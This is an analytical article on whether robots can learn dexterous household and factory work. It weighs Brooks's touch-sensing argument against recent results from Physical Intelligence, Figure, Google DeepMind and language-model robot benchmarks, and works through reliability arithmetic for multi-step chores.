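Tedrake also said that robots need force and touch sensors. Brooks considers this the central problem and argues that more video will not solve it. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he criticizes the humanoid makers Figure and Tesla for planning to teach robots manual skills from video of people at work. Video records where the fingers go but not how hard they press or whether the object is starting to slip.

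His evidence comes from research on the human hand. Its hairless skin has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip, and biologists have found fifteen families of nerve cells involved in touch. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object beginning to slip, and others detect stretching of the skin. Muscles and tendons also sense force. In an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetized, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long, although she can still feel the rest of her hand.

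The companies reply that learning from raw data worked for speech, images and text, so it should work for robot hands. Brooks says the data in those cases was not raw. Speech systems first slice the sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, using methods telephone engineers developed to keep what a listener needs. The networks that transformed image recognition detect the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, a design inspired by the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models work on pieces of written words, and writing is a technology for storing language. People have spent more than a century learning to record and replay sound and pictures, but they have no equivalent for touch, so nobody knows what a robot should record.

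This is a good reason to expect difficulty, but not failure. Newer image models have much less of that structure built in and still work well with enough data. The match experiment shows what happens when a person suddenly loses a sense she has always relied on, whereas a robot that never had touch might learn to manage without it. Readers raised similar objections with Brooks, and one mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that without touch nobody can find the right object in a pocket they can't see into.

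Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. He separately predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". The first forecast is partly about legs, because a walking robot needs powerful motors to keep its balance and can injure people if it falls. He advises staying three metres away from a full-sized humanoid. Robots on wheels avoid most of this danger, and Brooks expects future "humanoids" to have them. His forecast could therefore be right about today's humanoids even if a general-purpose robot on wheels arrives sooner.

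### What cameras have managed without touch

Brooks illustrated his argument with fifteen household tasks that his Robust.AI colleague Benjie Holson had proposed as a "Humanoid Olympics". Holson had picked tasks he thought existing methods could not do. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, he wrote that using a key would take high precision and difficult movements within the hand.

Three months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) showed robots with two-fingered grippers using a key, spreading peanut butter and washing a greasy pan. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* counts 11 of the 15 tasks as done. The robots had no force sensors. Holson explains that a wrist camera can show the rubber fingers bending, or the knife pressing into the bread, and that the model can infer the force from this.

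Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its existing robot model on less than nine hours of data for most tasks, and the robots succeeded 52% of the time on average. A vision-language model with the same fine-tuning but no earlier robot training never succeeded, so the robots' success depended on the company's large collection of robot data. The grippers were physically unable to do two of the hardest tasks, which were turning a dress shirt the right way out (the gripper did not fit inside the sleeve) and peeling an orange without a tool.

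Brooks had told a reader that current approaches "won't be able to learn to do the tasks. Period." Within months, that proved wrong for several of the tasks he had endorsed. In *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, Holson admitted that his own assumptions had been wrong too, and cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. But a robot that fails almost half the time is far from profitable, and Holson warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might stop it from working. Brooks's commercial forecast therefore still stands. Figure, one of the companies he criticized, has also added touch sensors and palm cameras to its latest system, which suggests it no longer thinks ordinary cameras are enough.

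### The cost of precision

Moving from a demonstration to a dependable product may take much more data when the work is delicate. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured how the number of demonstrations a robot needs grows as the permitted error shrinks. They used a simulated arm and three tasks: pushing a square peg into a hole, stacking two thin blocks, and rolling a ball to a target. For the peg, they varied the clearance between 4 and 10 millimetres and trained more than 100 policies across the three tasks. They found that

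log N = m / (P − c) + n,

where N is the number of demonstrations, P is the permitted error, and m and n are constants for a given task and success rate. The constant c is the finest precision the set-up can reach. As P approaches c, the fraction grows without limit, and N grows faster than exponentially.

For the peg, c was 2.35 millimetres. Putting the team's other constants into the formula, with logarithms to base 2, gives these approximate requirements:

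| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 300,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 29 million |

The largest numbers extrapolate far beyond the data the team trained on, so only their rough size is meaningful. Still, the table shows why a robot that succeeds at a delicate task half the time may be a long way from succeeding nine times out of ten.

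More varied training may not make robots more precise. Xu and colleagues describe generalization and precision as largely separate kinds of progress, because examples from a thousand kitchens teach a robot to recognize more sinks but not necessarily to hold a peg straighter. One of their comparisons suggests that variety can even reduce precision. When they varied only the objects' positions, rather than their positions, angles and sizes, c fell to 1 millimetre. A general-purpose robot has to cope with variation in all three at once.

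Better equipment and teaching also change the limit. Removing the wrist camera raised c to 3.85 millimetres. Clearer demonstrations, in which the arm inserted the peg directly without corrective alignment movements at the hole, lowered it to 1.27. The first result supports Brooks's view that sensors matter, although the sensor here was a camera.

The law comes from simulation and from small policies that learned only by imitation, without earlier robot training. Physical Intelligence's robots start with a great deal of such training, and ScaleVLA's large language model made it better at inserting a real plug, so broad knowledge can sometimes help with fine control. Practice may help too. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence describe using reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves through its own attempts,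 to go beyond what imitation can teach. Nobody has yet shown whether the law holds for robots that learn this way.

### The precedent of self-driving cars

Both sides cite self-driving cars. Holson points out that Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, had cars on the road in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. A fifteen-year wait from Physical Intelligence's demonstrations in December 2025 would end in 2040. Levine expects robots to spread faster than cars did, partly because their mistakes usually do less harm, but homes vary much more than roads.

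Goldberg cites Waymo as proof that engineering and learning work best together. But Wayve, whose chief executive appears in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, bet on a single learned network in 2017. It now has carmakers such as Nissan as customers, so driving doesn't settle which method is better.

The example of self-driving cars supports expecting a long delay between a good demonstration and a dependable service, though not any particular number of years. It also suggests that the first useful robots will have people on call. Brooks notes that "self-driving" once meant a car that needed no human control, and now includes cars that get occasional help from remote staff. He thinks the rate of human intervention will decide whether such cars make money, and the same should apply to robots. If a robot needs two minutes of help three times an hour,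 one person can look after ten of them. If it needs that help thirty times an hour, it takes up all of one person's time and saves no labor.

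## What tests in new homes, tasks and workplaces show

Levine and Brooks both made their forecasts in September 2025. Since then, companies have tested robots in rented homes, on chores that weren't in the training data, and on a working car production line. Outsiders have also begun to compare rival models on the same tasks. The results so far mostly support the optimists on generalization and the sceptics on reliability.

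### Unfamiliar homes

When Physical Intelligence announced its model π0.5 in April 2025, it argued that doing a simple task correctly in a new place was harder than acrobatics. A robot cleaning an unfamiliar home has to pick up each spoon by the handle and each plate by the edge, even if its training data never included that spoon or plate and both are in a pile of dirty dishes.

The company later compared π0.5 with its successor, π0.7. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, tested both models on 14 jobs, such as tidying up or cleaning a spill, in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from the training data. π0.7 did far better, but the test was lenient. Each job was given as three to six instructions, and the team scored the share the robot followed, so a robot could score well without finishing the job.

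Figure set itself a stricter test. On 17 September 2026 its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its humanoid was working in them "without any new training". The robot, running a model called Helix 2.5, had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold a towel, or make a bed. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from the Chinese news service 腾讯科技, reports that only a completely finished chore counted and that a trial failed if a person stepped in for safety. Another Chinese report, 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), counts 237 successes in 420 trials, or 56%.

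Figure calls this result zero-shot, meaning the robot had no training in those homes or with those toys, towels and bedding. But Figure had trained a separate policy for each chore on data from other places, so the test measures generalization to new places and objects but not to new tasks.

Helix 2.5 had first trained on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people going about everyday activities. As a control, the test included an identical network trained on the same chore data but without Index, which succeeded only 9% of the time. Together with Xiaomi's experiment, this is good evidence that recordings of people can replace much of the robot data that Goldberg finds missing. 腾讯科技 reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or some 350,000 hours a week, which is 35 times Generalist's pace in late 2025. At that rate, collecting Goldberg's 876 million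 hours would still take 48 years.

Figure trained Helix 2.5 on Index starting from random weights, whereas the previous version, Helix 02, started from a vision-language model. Figure and Generalist have now both trained robot models without starting from a pretrained language model, which weakens the argument that robots will inherit their abilities from chatbots.

爱范儿 also reports that Helix 2.5 did as well in the 30 homes as Helix 02 had at a single site where Figure had collected training data, and that it needed half as much data for the chores. If so, unfamiliar surroundings may no longer be the main reason the robot fails; making a bed, for example, is hard for it even in a room it has trained in.

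Adcock posted four hours of video from the homes, far more than the usual edited clip. But divided among the 420 trials, that is only 34 seconds each, too little time to put away a dozen toys, so the video can't show every attempt unless Figure sped it up. The trials also average only 14 per home, and an overall success rate of 56% could hide a few homes where the robot almost never succeeded.

### Unfamiliar tasks and robots

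RT-2 could find new objects but could not make new movements. π0.7 has partly overcome that limit. It pressed the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a cooker and wiped a pair of headphones, although Physical Intelligence had collected no robot data for these tasks. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on tasks in the training data, and between 60% and 80% both on new tasks and on familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them.

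π0.7 could not do longer jobs from a single request. It failed when asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, because the job has several stages and takes up to five minutes. It could do the job if a person talked it through the steps, such as opening the air fryer and picking up the potato. The team then trained a second model on those spoken steps to coach the robot, which performed about as well as with a person.

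This partly answers Ryan Julian's worry about the effort needed to collect varied data. Talking a robot through a chore takes much less work than steering its arms hundreds of times, but somebody still has to do it for each long chore. In another of the team's experiments, removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks far more than removing a random fifth, which supports Julian's view of what data is worth collecting.

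Ai and colleagues admit they can't say for certain which tasks are new to the model. Their robot data contained no air-fryer episodes, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in datasets from elsewhere. The model may be recombining pieces it has already learned. This matters little for cooking a potato, but it matters for predicting how the model will handle a chore whose pieces it hasn't learned.

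Physical Intelligence also tested whether a skill could move to another robot. It had collected its laundry data mainly on small, light arms, and none of it on the UR5e, a longer and heavier industrial arm. With two UR5e arms, π0.7 folded shirts 80% of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who had never folded a shirt with those arms either, managed 80.6% over 30 trials. The robot gripped the cloth from straight above, whereas people steering the smaller arms usually tilted the gripper.

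That transfer is impressive, but the comparison makes the robot look more capable than it is. The operators had no practice beforehand and only three attempts each, on a machine that is awkward to steer. A robot that matches them is still far worse than a person folding a shirt by hand.

π0.7 had at least trained on other tasks with the UR5e. Dream Labs claims more for Dream-1, released in October 2026, which it says can control robots that appear nowhere in its training data. The launch page shows the model working at 12 partners' and testers' sites, sorting sweets and putting an apple in a box, and even running the PR2, the old research robot Levine started with. The company limits the claim to two-armed robots with simple grippers and describes the results as "early signs". It also labels its simulated examples as picked, with up to five for each of 27 robots. A picked clip proves that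 something worked once. It can't tell a buyer how often it works, and since the clips from outside sites run at eight times normal speed, ten seconds of video represents 80 seconds of waiting.

Generalist's GEN-1.5 can attempt a new task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, which goes into the model's short-term memory without further training. Generalist reports an average success rate of 59% over ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. Ten small training updates on five minutes of demonstrations raised that to 83%. Generalist compares the one-demonstration result with that of GPT-3, a 2020 language model that averaged about 45% on language tasks after one example. Both models have a similar ability to pick up a task from one example, but their tasks are too different for the percentages to be compared.

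GEN-1.5 also improvised with other tools. After learning to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, it used a banana as a brush, and with a dustpan it scooped the block up and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist says skills learned from one demonstration are more brittle than fine-tuned ones, and it does not give the number of trials. The tasks are also much shorter than a household chore.

### Language models at the controls

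In all these tests, a company evaluated its own model on tasks it had chosen. Careful companies can still learn a lot this way, as Figure's control experiment shows. But their results can't show how a rival's model would have done on the same tasks, or how the robot would do on tasks the company didn't choose.

Outsiders have begun to run common tests, and general language models have done surprisingly well in them. These models look at camera images, write and run code that moves the robot, check what happened and try again, whereas RT-2 outputs a stream of movements. In September 2026 an OpenAI employee had GPT-6 Astra paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, thought the fifth version was astonishingly good.

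In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) ran a more systematic test, giving language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, then ten scored attempts in scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. It could keep only the notes and code it had written during practice. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

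Those totals mix very different kinds of task. GPT-6.2 Astra always managed to play a melody on a toy piano, add a number on an abacus and fit a part onto a cart, and like every other model, it always walked to its goal. These four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. It succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. The models did worst at housework. In 90 attempts by all the models together, five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

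Simulators handle friction and soft materials badly, as Goldberg points out, so tests on real robots matter more. XDOF, a robot infrastructure company, runs a test in which two-armed robots attempt each of 16 tasks 30 times. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. Each full test has 480 trials, so chance can't explain the increase. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot in a rope and to spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

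A model can recognize an object and still handle it badly. In a simulated test called RoboColiseum, described in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a language model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it clumsily. When told to grip the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands. The four language models tested, all older than GPT-6.2 Astra, beat specialized robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but a specialized model beat all four at jobs such as opening doors and pouring.

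Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks into one ranking. By late November, language models had taken the top two places, ahead of every model designed for robots. Playground offers evaluations to model developers, so it gains from interest in its rankings, but it isn't promoting a model of its own.

A high benchmark rank does not yet mean that a model can do useful work. On the hardest tasks in one benchmark with real robots, the best language model completes one in ten, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing. Those figures seem to include failed attempts, because Playground expects fewer failures alone to cut them tenfold. If so, each attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $12, or some $230 an hour, whereas Dream Labs charges from $3 an hour for Dream-1.

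Playground calculates that the best model would finish nine in ten of those tasks within a year if progress continued at the pace since September. At the average pace of the last two years, it would finish about a quarter. The faster trend depends heavily on two releases. In the eight days when Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out, the leading model's odds of outscoring π0, Physical Intelligence's 2024 model, rose from about 20:1 to about 100:1. Two such large jumps are a reason to take the optimists more seriously, but they are a poor basis for forecasting a year ahead.

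It is also unclear how much these models' success depends on robot training. Playground finds that language models that are better at coding are usually better at controlling robots, but GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are much better at it than their coding skill would predict. Playground attributes this to their developers fine-tuning them for robots, though it notes that public results can't settle whether they did. If so, the recent jump is due less to general progress in language models than it appears, and more to companies choosing to train their models for robots.

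Results also depend on how the model controls the robot. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. A general model that plans and a fast, specialized model that moves the robot may therefore work better together than either would alone.

### Reliable enough to pay for

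Google DeepMind already uses a pair of models to control a robot in factories. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's latest vision-language-action model in November 2026. At Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, this model controlled the arms and hands of Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, while a second Gemini model kept track of the job. The robot moved metal brackets from bins into containers in the order the production line needed, and it succeeded 96% of the time.

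Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that a few weeks of extra training brought large gains and that performance dropped only slightly on the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). But this was a proof of concept, and according to the same report, the companies did not disclose the number of trials, how long they lasted or how fast the line ran. The 96% success rate also comes from a narrow job with extra training. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) summarizes Google DeepMind's own broader tests, in which the new model closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time, up from zero, but swept rubbish into a dustpan only 52% of the time.

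Whether 96% is good depends on how many things have to go right in a row. If each step of a chore succeeds with probability p, failures are independent and the robot never corrects one, it finishes n steps with probability

P = pⁿ.

A robot that completes each step 96% of the time would finish a 20-step chore about 44% of the time (0.96²⁰). At 99% per step, it would finish about 82% of the time. To finish the chore 99% of the time, it could fail only about one step in 2,000.

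Robots correct some of their mistakes, which changes the result a great deal. If a robot has probability d of noticing a failure and being able to try again, and the second try is as likely to work as the first, each step succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)dp. The last column below assumes that d is 80%.

| Success per step | 20-step chore, no retries | 20-step chore, one retry after 80% of failures |
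|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 57% |
| 96% | 44% | 83% |
| 99% | 82% | 96% |

So a robot that succeeds at 96% of steps and usually notices its mistakes does about as well as one that succeeds at 99% and never notices any. Levine's story of the laundry robot putting back the second shirt is therefore more important than it may seem. Noticing a mistake doesn't help when the robot can't undo it, as with a dropped glass.

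Failures also tend to cluster rather than occur independently. A robot that can't grip one shiny plate will probably fail with the whole set. For the same average success rate per step, clustering means more runs with no failures, but also more homes where the robot is useless.

By the same formula, a robot that puts away each toy with 96% reliability and never corrects a mistake would clear 14 toys 56% of the time, which matches Figure's result. Figure's 56% covers three different chores, so this is only an illustration, but Helix 2.5 could be quite good at individual movements and still fail at almost half its chores.

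A factory can tolerate more failures than a home because people are already nearby. If Apollo 2 picked a bracket every 30 seconds and the 96% referred to single brackets, it would fail about five times an hour. If each failure took a worker two minutes to fix, one worker could look after six robots. If the 96% referred to full containers, the robot could need much less help. Nobody outside the project can work out whether the robot would save money without knowing which the figure referred to.

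The record of Figure's robots in a car factory has a similar gap, because it counts the parts loaded but not how often a person had to help. *Figure's Deployment Data Flywheel*, a page from the investment research firm Sacra, says that the Figure 02 robot worked ten-hour shifts for 11 months at BMW and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Sacra's company profile, *figure ai*, adds that Figure redesigned the forearm and wrist electronics after problems there and has since deployed 40 newer robots at the same plant. The return to the plant suggests that BMW saw some value in the robots. But a buyer would learn more from an hourly failure rate, like the one Goldberg gives for Ambi's parcel sorters, than from a count of parts.
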